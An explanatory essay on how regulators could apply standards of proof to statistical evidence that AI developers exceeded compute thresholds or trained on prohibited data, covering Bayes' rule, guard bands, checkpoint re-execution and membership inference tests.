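# Standards of proof for penalizing AI developers on statistical evidence

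## What a standard of proof is and what a test result can show

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before finding that someone broke a rule. The idea comes from the courts, but any agency that imposes penalties needs one. Few outsiders can watch a company build an AI model, so regulators will often have to apply their standard to statistical evidence, meaning an estimate with a margin of error or a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Judges already meet such evidence in antitrust, employment discrimination and voting rights cases, according to Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), a chapter of the scientific manual written for US judges.

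The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Suppose a developer declares that a training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and notifies nobody. The regulator learns from the data centre that the run occupied 5,000 chips for 80 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the regulator assumes that these achieved 40% of their maximum. Multiplying the four numbers gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold.

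With 23% instead of 40%, the same records give 8 × 10²⁴, the figure the developer declared. Both percentages are plausible, since *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. The run exceeds the limit if the percentage is above about 29%.

The gap between the two totals does not show that the developer lied, either. Besides counting chips and hours, an analyst can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes it hard to attribute a mismatch to fraud. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Most of the uncertainty in the regulator's case comes from facts that only the developer has, so full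 disclosure reduces it considerably. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose technical details Meta published, a simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a much more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

Disputes like this can arise under three kinds of rule. Compute limits impose duties or prohibitions based on how much computation is used to train a model. Training-data restrictions forbid training on particular material, such as an unlawfully obtained dataset. Rules on honest safety evaluation require developers to test their models for dangerous behavior under genuine conditions and report the results truthfully.

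### The ladder of standards

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Suppose the evidence leaves 23% and 40% equally plausible. The developer wins if the regulator bears the burden, but loses if the developer has to prove its own declaration. American writers often use "burden of proof" to mean the standard as well, which causes confusion because a legislature can change one without changing the other.

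A standard of proof also expresses how much risk of error a society will accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) describes it this way, following the US Supreme Court, and ranks the American standards. Preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities, requires only that a fact be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Clear and convincing evidence requires that the fact be highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, requires the jury to be firmly convinced, but not mathematically certain. Anti-doping bodies use another intermediate standard, comfortable satisfaction. Weaker standards, such as probable cause, allow the police to search or arrest someone but do not settle guilt.

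In *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, Clermont observes that standards of proof could logically have formed a continuum but in practice divide into three, and he looks to psychology for the reason.

Statutes and jury instructions define standards of proof in words, but researchers have asked judges to put numbers on them. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers from 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

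| Standard of proof | Usual meaning | Judges' average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced | 90.1% | 7.0 |

These were the judges who happened to attend, so the averages are rough, but they agree with older work. A 1971 survey put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 89%, and a 1982 survey of federal judges by McCauliff put it at 90.3%. The disagreement among judges matters more. For clear and convincing evidence, a judge one standard deviation below the average would accept 63%, while one standard deviation above it, a judge would require 84%.

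Courts mostly refuse to adopt such figures as law. In *In re As.H.*, a 2004 District of Columbia case, a robbery victim rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority overturned the finding of guilt, partly because the 1971 survey suggested that hardly any judge would convict at 80%. The dissenting judge called quantifying reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". In another case, Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical probabilities help in gambling and scientific research but are unlikely to help a jury. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that figures could overwhelm evidence that can't be quantified.

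*Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of experiments on juror comprehension, found that verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard rose when the instructions stated it as a probability, but not when they defined it only in legal language. McCauliff likewise concluded that the ambiguity of the verbal standards confuses the people who must apply them.

The objections carry less weight for an enforcement agency than for a jury, which can weigh a witness's testimony without naming a percentage. An agency that runs a statistical test must choose how high a reading counts as an alarm, and that choice determines how many innocent developers the test will flag, even if no one writes the number down.

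### Catching violators and being sure about them

People who describe a violation as "probabilistically detectable" may mean that violators get caught only some of the time, or that the evidence against a suspect leaves room for doubt. In the first sense, an inspector who visits one data centre in ten, and finds complete training logs there, catches about a tenth of violators and can be nearly certain about each one. In the second sense, an alarm on electricity use might go off for every violator and also for 5% of compliant developers. If 2% of developers are in violation, only 29% of the developers who set it off are violators.

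Erben and colleagues name two worries about compute reporting that roughly follow this division. The first is that a provider may hide a training run altogether, making it hard to find. The second is that a provider may declare a run but understate its size, in which case the regulator knows where to look but may still be unable to tell how large the run was.

Low detection rates and doubt about a particular suspect also call for different remedies. Regulators can address low detection rates with more inspections or with heavier fines for the few violators they catch. Neither makes an individual finding more reliable, and a heavier fine makes a mistaken finding more harmful. To resolve doubt about a suspect, regulators need better measurements or further evidence.

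A test's power is the share of violators it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of compliant developers it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a developer raises both, so a regulator who wants to miss fewer violators while using the same test will accuse more innocent developers.

### From a test result to a probability

Power is the probability that a test flags a developer who is in violation, and the false positive rate is the probability that it flags one who is not. A decision-maker needs to know the probability that a flagged developer is in violation. Calculating this also requires the base rate, which is the share of all tested developers who are in violation.

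Suppose a test has 80% power and a 1% false positive rate, and the base rate of violations is 2%. Of 10,000 training runs, 200 break the rule, and the test flags 160 of them. The other 9,800 comply, and the test flags 98 of them. So 160 of the 258 flagged runs, or 62%, are violations.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

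posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate of two violators for every 98 compliant developers gives prior odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the developer violated the rule than if it complied. For a flag from this test, it is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 80 to 49, which is a probability of 80 / (80 + 49), again 62%. This posterior probability is the probability of a violation given the evidence.

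Although the test has a false positive rate of only 1%, almost two in five of the developers it flags are innocent, because compliant developers outnumber violators by 49 to 1. On the judges' figures, the 62% probability that a flagged developer committed a violation would satisfy the preponderance standard but fall well short of clear and convincing evidence. Whether a court should rest a finding on a bare percentage is a separate dispute. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 99%, or about one fifth, so it lowers the probability of a violation from 2% to 0.4%.

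A second test can remove much of the doubt. If it has the same error rates, is independent of the first, and also comes back positive, the regulator multiplies the odds by 80 again, to 6,400 to 49, a probability of about 99%. In the imaginary population, the second test flags 128 of the 160 violators the first test flagged, and only about one of the 98 innocent developers.

That step requires the two tests to be independent. This means that compliant developers wrongly flagged by the first test are no more likely than other compliant developers to fail the second, and that the first result also makes no difference to the second among violators. Two compute estimates that both assume 40% chip utilization are not independent, because if the assumption is wrong for a developer, both estimates will be wrong.

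Suppose that half of each test's false positives come from a flaw that the two tests share, and that the tests remain independent for violators. An innocent developer who has failed the first test then has about a 50% chance of failing the second, compared with 1% if the tests were fully independent. The second positive has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the probability of a violation from 62% to only 72%. Even if the shared flaw accounts for just a tenth of false positives, two positives give a probability of 92%, compared with 99% under full independence. If the second test only repeats the first on the same data, the probability stays at 62%.

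Errors of this sort can affect everyone who observes an industry from outside. When a developer publishes no details, the research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This method will overstate the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than its rivals, and so will every other estimate based on the same reasoning. If three analysts reason this way and agree on a figure, their agreement does not amount to three independent pieces of evidence. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, and that most of those released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*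 (2026).

The false positive rate has to be estimated by running the test on developers known to be compliant. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific…* (2024), written about forensic experts, argues that such trials should shape how much weight a listener gives to an expert's likelihood ratio. If a test has produced no false alarms in 100 trials on compliant runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, the probability of a violation after a flag in the worked example is 35%, too low even for a preponderance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a false alarm, and a regulator may struggle to find 300 large training runs whose details are known.

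### The prosecutor's fallacy

The chance that a compliant developer gets flagged is different from the chance that a flagged developer is compliant. In the example above, the test wrongly flags 98 runs, which are 1% of the 9,800 compliant runs but 38% of the 258 flagged runs. Concluding from the 1% figure that a flagged developer is 99% likely to be guilty confuses the two chances, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

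Kaye and Stern call this error the transposition fallacy and find it in opinions at every level of the American courts. It often involves the p-value, which is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if chance alone were at work. In *Vasquez v. Hillery* (1986), a case about the exclusion of Black citizens from grand juries, the Supreme Court referred to a probability of 2 in 1,000 "that the phenomenon was attributable to chance". The calculation assumed that chance was the explanation, so it could not show how likely that explanation was. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), a DNA analyst made the same error by treating the rarity of a genetic match as the probability that the defendant was not the source of the sample.

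The most instructive example for regulators may be *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007), a drug injury case in which the plaintiff relied on a result with a p-value of 0.15. She argued that this meant "85% certainty" and so easily met the preponderance standard. In AI enforcement, the same reasoning would assign an 85% probability of violation to a developer who fails a test that wrongly flags 15% of compliant developers. If the test catches 80% of violators and 2% of developers commit the violation, the probability is just under 10%.

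A developer's lawyer can make the opposite mistake of concluding that the result proves nothing because the test would also have flagged 98 innocent runs. The result has raised the probability of a violation from 2% to 62%, and regulators should not ignore that increase.

### Running many tests

A regulator will usually run more than one test. Suppose it supervises 30 developers, all compliant, and gives each 10 independent tests with a 1% false positive rate. The chance that all 300 tests produce no false positives is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So there is about a 95% chance of at least one false positive, and on average there will be three. Each developer has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least one test.

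In Kaye and Stern's courtroom example, an analyst examines twenty divisions of a company and finds one with a disparity that is significant at the 5% level. This should not be surprising, because chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty.

One remedy is a stricter alarm level. To hold the chance of any false alarm across the 300 tests to about 5%, the regulator can divide 5% by 300 and require each test to have a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 6,000. But a stricter level also misses more violators. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, a test that catches 80% of violators at the 1% level would catch only about 34% at the stricter one. Retesting after a first alarm often misses fewer violators than a stricter level does. An independent second test at the 1% level would reduce the average number of false alarms from three to 0.03.

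A regulator who reports the one failed test out of ten and omits the nine passes badly distorts the evidence. If all ten tests look for the same violation, independently and with 80% power, a real violator would fail about eight of them. One failure and nine passes are then about 22,000 times more probable for a compliant developer than for a violator. Kaye and Stern suggest asking an expert witness which other analyses were considered and what they showed, and they discuss having experts specify their analysis before collecting the data. Both practices would suit an AI regulator.

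### When nobody knows the base rate

The worked example assumed a base rate of 2%. No regulator has a reliable figure for how many AI developers exceed compute limits or train on forbidden data, and the probability of violation after a positive result depends heavily on that rate. A single positive from the same test gives a 7% probability of violation if the base rate is 0.1%, and 90% if it is 10%.

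One response, described in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), is for forensic experts to report likelihood ratios and leave both the prior and the posterior probability to the judge or jury. An expert on compute measurement can say how much more probable a reading would be if the developer had exceeded the limit than if it had not, but has no special knowledge of how honest developers are. This approach keeps assumptions about honesty out of the technical evidence, but whoever decides the case still has to form a view of the prior, which is hard to estimate.

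The decision-maker can make that easier by instead calculating how common violations would have to be for the evidence to meet the standard. The table gives this rate for the worked test, using the judges' averages for the two higher standards and 50% for preponderance.

| Standard to meet | Base rate needed with one positive | Base rate needed with two independent positives |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (above 50%) | 1.2% | 0.02% |
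| Clear and convincing (73.4%) | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (90.1%) | 10% | 0.14% |

People who disagree mildly about how often developers cheat will reach different verdicts after one positive result. Two positive results are enough to meet the highest standard for anyone who believes that at least about one developer in 700 cheats. Strong evidence makes the dispute over the base rate less important, which is a good reason to collect more evidence before arguing about the base rate.

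A regulator can also try to measure the base rate, either directly, by fully auditing randomly chosen developers, or, in a large population, by calculating it from the overall share of flags. In the example, the test flagged 2.58% of runs. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 79% (the power minus the false positive rate) gives the 2% base rate. The second method would not work with 30 developers, because the estimate would depend entirely on whether the test flagged one of them or none.

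The regulator doesn't have to start from the group average for every developer. An employee's credible report might raise the probability of a violation to 20% before any test, and a single positive result would then raise it to 95%. The regulator must not count that report again as confirmation of the result.

In the case of the 5,000 chips, the probability that the run crossed the limit depends on a base rate, which is how often comparable runs achieve each level of utilization. If every utilization figure between 20% and 60% were equally likely, that probability would be 78%, which is above the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence. But the range of published figures does not justify assuming that they are equally likely. If half of comparable runs achieved less than 29%, the same records would give a probability of 50%, and the party with the burden of proof would lose.

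## Evidence that a compute limit was exceeded

Current compute thresholds trigger duties but do not stop anyone from training a larger model. Examples are the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic, which called the California figure a starting point when it backed the bill, has argued since June 2026 for 10²⁵ instead.

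Some proposed international agreements include hard caps, which would forbid training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds caps in four, set at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two.

An enforcer has to prove how large the run was if the law caps compute, but under a duty to notify, a large run is lawful and the violation is failing to report it. The EU duty also arises once a provider knows a run will cross the threshold, so the provider's knowledge can matter as well as the run's size. Erben and colleagues think providers have a reliable estimate of that size by the time they commit chips to a run, which happens at most about two weeks before training starts.

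### Counting from the chips and counting from the model

The estimate for the 5,000 chips came from the hardware method:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The other method starts from the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the analyst counts only those.

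Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The detailed calculation came out 6% higher, partly because about 5% of the training used very long texts, which take more computation per token than the simple formula assumes. The two figures are close, so the simple formula loses little accuracy. But both come from the model method, so comparing them doesn't show whether an estimate from chip records would agree.

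An inspector can still check the declared figures against chip records. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Those chips would need 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or 67 days at 40% utilization. If the records showed a run of only 30 days, the implied utilization would be about 90%, far above the usual range of 20% to 60%, and the inspector would have good reason to question the declared figures.

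Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because developers guard chip counts and running times less closely than model designs, and the data centre's owner can confirm those figures. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require more assumptions. A regulator with the power to demand documents can request the information needed for both methods.

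Each method has its own typical errors. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format can get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. Chip records also cover everything the chips did during the period, which may include work for customers or for another model.

A raw count of chip activity can exceed the legal total for training compute even when the developer has declared the right number, because the count includes work that the law lets developers exclude. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. They must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training material that another model produced),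 including any data they later discarded. Honest analysts who use different definitions will also reach different totals for the same run. Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out, although they note that the preamble to the AI Act lists it.

### A tenfold gap and a 30% margin

Earlier researchers found that the two methods' results differed by at most a factor of two when some of the inputs had to be guessed, and were similar when developers disclosed everything. Erben and colleagues set their tenfold criterion for non-compliance far above this, so an honest developer should almost never meet it by chance.

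A tenfold threshold will also miss most dishonest developers. Suppose that honest estimates fall within a factor of two of each other 95% of the time, and that a developer reports one estimate correctly but understates the other by a factor of five. The gap will exceed tenfold only if chance adds another factor of two in the same direction, which happens about once in 40 cases. A developer who understates both estimates by the same factor adds nothing to the gap. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing declared figures cannot detect this kind of fraud, and that the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to do so.

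The 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines sets how accurate a provider's own compute estimate must be. Providers may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is over the 10²⁵ threshold. The margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵ or set how certain the Commission must be before it rejects a provider's figure.

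### Deriving a guard band

A regulator that acted on every estimate above 10²⁵ would accuse about half of the developers whose runs were exactly at the limit, since random error is as likely to push an estimate up as down. A guard band prevents this by requiring the estimate to exceed the limit by some margin before the regulator makes a finding.

The size of the margin depends on how wrong the estimates tend to be. Formulas for estimating compute multiply uncertain numbers together, so their errors multiply too, and it is natural to assume that the logarithm of the overall error follows a bell curve, which makes the error lognormal. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, then 1.96 standard deviations of that logarithm equal the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. The standard deviation, σ, is therefore 0.693 / 1.96, or about 0.35.

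The compliant developer most at risk of a false accusation is the one exactly at the limit. To hold that developer's risk to 5%, the regulator sets the line for a finding 1.645 standard deviations above the limit:

10²⁵ × e^(1.645 × 0.354) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For a 1% risk, the multiplier is 2.326 instead of 1.645, and the line moves to 2.3 × 10²⁵. The table gives the chance of a finding for runs of different true sizes.

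| True training compute (FLOP) | No guard band | Line at 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Line at 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁴ (compliant) | 26% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ (at the limit) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 87% | 31% | 12% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 97.5% | 62% | 36% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 99.9% | 93% | 78% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

The guard band protects compliant developers but lets most small violations through, though large ones remain easy to prove. With the stricter line, a developer who uses twice the permitted compute avoids a finding almost two-thirds of the time.

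The regulator's estimate for the 5,000 chips was 1.4 × 10²⁵. That is over the limit but below both lines, so the regulator could not make a finding on this evidence. If more precise records put the true figure within 30% of the estimate 95% of the time, the two lines would fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ and 1.37 × 10²⁵, and the same estimate would be just above both.

The factor of two is a rough input because it describes how far two estimates differ from each other, while the regulator needs to know how far one estimate differs from the truth. If the two methods err independently and equally, each is more accurate than the gap between them suggests, and the 1% line could drop from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. If they share a source of error, they can agree closely and both be wrong, and the guard band is then too small. Regulators could measure each method's error by testing it on runs whose true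 size they know.

### Who bears the doubt

Engineers faced this problem long before AI regulators did, because factories check parts against tolerances with imperfect gauges. The international reference for such decisions is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, from a joint committee of measurement organisations. The same guidance, published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. Whoever sets the acceptance limit decides how to divide the risk between consumer and producer.

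For a compute limit, the position of the guard band depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show a violation, the band lies above the limit, and a finding at the 5% level requires an estimate above 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the developer must show compliance, the band lies below the limit, and the developer needs an estimate under 5.6 × 10²⁴. Neither side can prove its case with an estimate this rough if it falls between the two figures. A developer who had to prove compliance would therefore face an effective cap of little more than half the official one, unless it kept better records.

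A regulator could reasonably use the two bands for different purposes. It could ask for notification or further documents from any developer whose estimated compute exceeds 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since a mistaken request does a developer little harm, and penalize only developers whose estimates exceed the upper line.

The ISO/IEC guidance also distinguishes confidence that a particular item conforms from average confidence over many items. The guard band above sets a 5% cap on how often the regulator would wrongly accuse a developer at the limit, but it determines neither kind of confidence. Reading that 5% as a 95% probability of guilt would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that 98% of runs actually use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2% use 2 × 10²⁵. Only 53% of the runs with estimates above the 1.8 × 10²⁵ line would be violations. Moving the line to 2.3 × 10²⁵ would raise that share to 82%.

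### Estimates that are wrong in the same direction

A guard band protects against errors that are as likely to be high as low, but it does not correct bias, which pushes every estimate for a developer in the same direction.

Recent evidence suggests that outside estimates do have such a bias. Anthropic's McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, IT之家 reported. Anthropic had made an earlier correction in March 2025, when it told a writer that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

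Suppose a method estimates twice the true compute for developers who train unusually efficiently. A compliant run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then typically be estimated at about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The regulator would wrongly find a violation 38% of the time if it required an estimate above 1.8 × 10²⁵, and 16% of the time if it required one above 2.3 × 10²⁵. Without the bias, these rates were 1.1% and 0.2%. Repeating the estimate would not help, because the average of many biased estimates would approach 1.6 × 10²⁵.

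The regulator could also double the guard band and act only on estimates above 4.6 × 10²⁵. But the method does not overstate every developer's compute. If a developer's estimates are unbiased, doubling the band would cut the chance of a finding after a run of 3 × 10²⁵ from 78% to 12%. Correcting every estimate by the industry's average bias has a similar weakness, because it would still overstate the compute of the most efficient developers and would understate that of the least efficient.

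McCandlish's statement concerns estimates by people outside the company. It does not show that a regulator with chip logs would make the same mistake, although estimates from logs can also be biased, for example when the chips spent a third of their time on other work. The statement is a strong reason not to penalize anyone based only on a model's performance or published estimates. Only developers hold the records that would reveal the bias, and according to IT之家, the large laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

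### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can avoid much of this estimation by checking the developer's account of the run directly. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the developer keeps these along with the data and code, an inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the result matches the saved copy. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector repeats only a random selection of segments.

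Let f be the fraction of segments that would fail the check and n the number of segments that the inspector tests. Each test has a probability of 1 − f of finding nothing, so the chance of finding at least one bad segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If 10% are false, 29 checks are enough, and if 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000. In general, if a fraction f of the segments is false, the inspector needs about 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding one. This number hardly depends on the length of the run. For a run with 10,000 segments of equal size, 300 checks would repeat 3% of the computation.

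The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose and that the inspector recognises every false segment. If the inspector recognises only half of them, 300 checks detect at least one 78% of the time. Honest work can also fail a check, because chips introduce small random differences and the same training code seldom gives exactly the same result twice. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed for this reason, 300 checks would produce a false alarm for 26% of honest developers. An inspector should therefore repeat a failed check before drawing a conclusion.

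The idea of checking large training runs by sampling owes much to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, collect the fingerprints and ask the developer for training records that explain them. Later proposals sample segments of training instead of chips, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose an organisation with 100,000 H100 chips uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Each inspected chip has a 0.3% chance of holding an incriminating fingerprint, and 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding one.

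Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could monitor runs of this size across ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. An enforcer can compensate by halving the figure used in the calculation, but this requires more inspections. The scheme also needs chip features that, as Erben and colleagues noted in 2025, did not yet exist.

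Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They would re-run training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints on computers that both sides trust, so that the inspector learns the result without taking away the model or the data. Because matching checkpoints do not prove that the developer performed the declared training, they add other tests, such as checking that the model has memorized its most recent training data, as it should have. Some false records would contain a mismatch at only a few points. If one segment in 10,000 were bad, an inspector would need about 30,000 random checks, so for such cases they recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment instead.

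Re-running declared work appears in three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including one draft treaty. Four include cryptographic proof of training, a related method.

### Accounting for the remaining chips

Re-execution can confirm that a developer performed the training it declared, but cannot rule out additional, undeclared training. For example, a developer might truthfully declare a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with every declared segment passing re-execution, but omit a later stage that took the model over the limit.

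To close this gap, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the inspector measures the chips' total work and checks whether the declared work explains it. The inspector can use electricity meters to find how many hours the chips were active, but it is harder to work out how many operations they performed because chip utilization can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the task.

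The 5,000 chips were in use for 9.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, the declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken 5.6 million chip-hours, which leaves 42% of the time unexplained. At 23% utilization, the declared run would account for all of it. To avoid missing hidden work, an inspector has to assume that the developer used the chips efficiently, but an honest developer with slow software will then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilization on what developers achieve in practice, and even helping a slow developer reach that level. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work.

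In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies keep a database of all their workloads and the chip-hours each one used. They argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The 6% figure applies to how a company divides its computing among different uses, so a regulator could not simply adopt it as the error in the size of a single run.

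Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips that would record what each chip did, equipment that reads the data passing between chips, and sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-execution. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by national agencies. The technical layers still need considerable research and could probably be circumvented today. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how often they would reveal a violation.

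The six layers are valuable because they are largely independent. An engineer's account of an undeclared training stage does not depend on assumptions about utilization, so a regulator who has estimated 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from chip records would learn more from one credible witness than from another calculation using the same records.

### Finding undeclared sites

These methods apply to data centres the regulator knows about. To find others, regulators can use satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and reports from employees. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect reliably. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis of satellite images. At 40% utilization, a site with 10,000 such chips could perform 10²⁵ operations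 in about 29 days, so a cap well below 10²⁵ would be considerably harder to enforce.

Ownership records cover more chips than images do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, although a chip's owner is not always enough to determine its location.

Electricity records alone cannot identify an AI data centre, because a steady demand of 10 megawatts is also typical of cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Even a confirmed AI site shows only how much training its owner could have done, so a regulator would still need records, witnesses or an inspection to prove that a run exceeded the limit. If the rules require operators to declare their sites, however, failing to declare one is itself a violation, and the regulator can prove it without estimating compute.

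## Evidence that prohibited data was used in training

Training on a prohibited dataset takes no more chips or electricity than training on a permitted one, so the chip and electricity records that can reveal an oversized training run are of little use for detecting it. An enforcer can instead search the developer's files for the dataset or test the finished model for traces of it. Researchers have mostly studied tests on the model, because outsiders can run them without the developer's cooperation.

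### How a membership inference test works

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. It began as a way to measure privacy risks. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that models trained on commercial platforms could reveal whether a given record, such as a hospital patient's, was in the training data.

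The simplest test, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting its training data. The auditor runs the model on the text and records the probability it gave each token in turn. The loss is the negative of the average logarithm of these probabilities, so it is low if the model predicted the text well. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the text was in the training data.

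The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, not the probability that the developer used it. A standard legal notice is easy to predict, so it can have a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it. Later tests are meant to correct for this. One adjusts for how much a file-compression program can shrink the text, and another uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The strongest tests compare the model with a second model trained without the text.

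Two research teams measured the accuracy of such tests in October 2026 on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on texts matched for date, quality and vocabulary. They scored each test by how often it ranked a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing would score 50%. The best tests scored 68%. Results varied greatly with the material, and five of the tests averaged 97% on a set of school maths problems with the largest model. An error rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another.

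Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the one from the developer's own run, which used the same data without the insertions. Among documents the model had not seen before, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the gains varied so much that few documents stood out.

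The table shows the share of training texts that various tests caught at a 1% false positive rate. The last column applies Bayes' rule with the 2% base rate from the earlier examples.

| Text and test | Training texts caught | Likelihood ratio of a positive | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure, no comparison model | At most 1.6% | 1.6 | 3% |
| One exposure, near-identical comparison model | 3.8% | 3.8 | 7% |
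| Same, adjusted for the noise in each document's score | 8.8% | 8.8 | 15% |
| Four exposures, near-identical comparison model | 41% | 41 | 46% |
| Eight exposures, near-identical comparison model | 79% | 79 | 62% |
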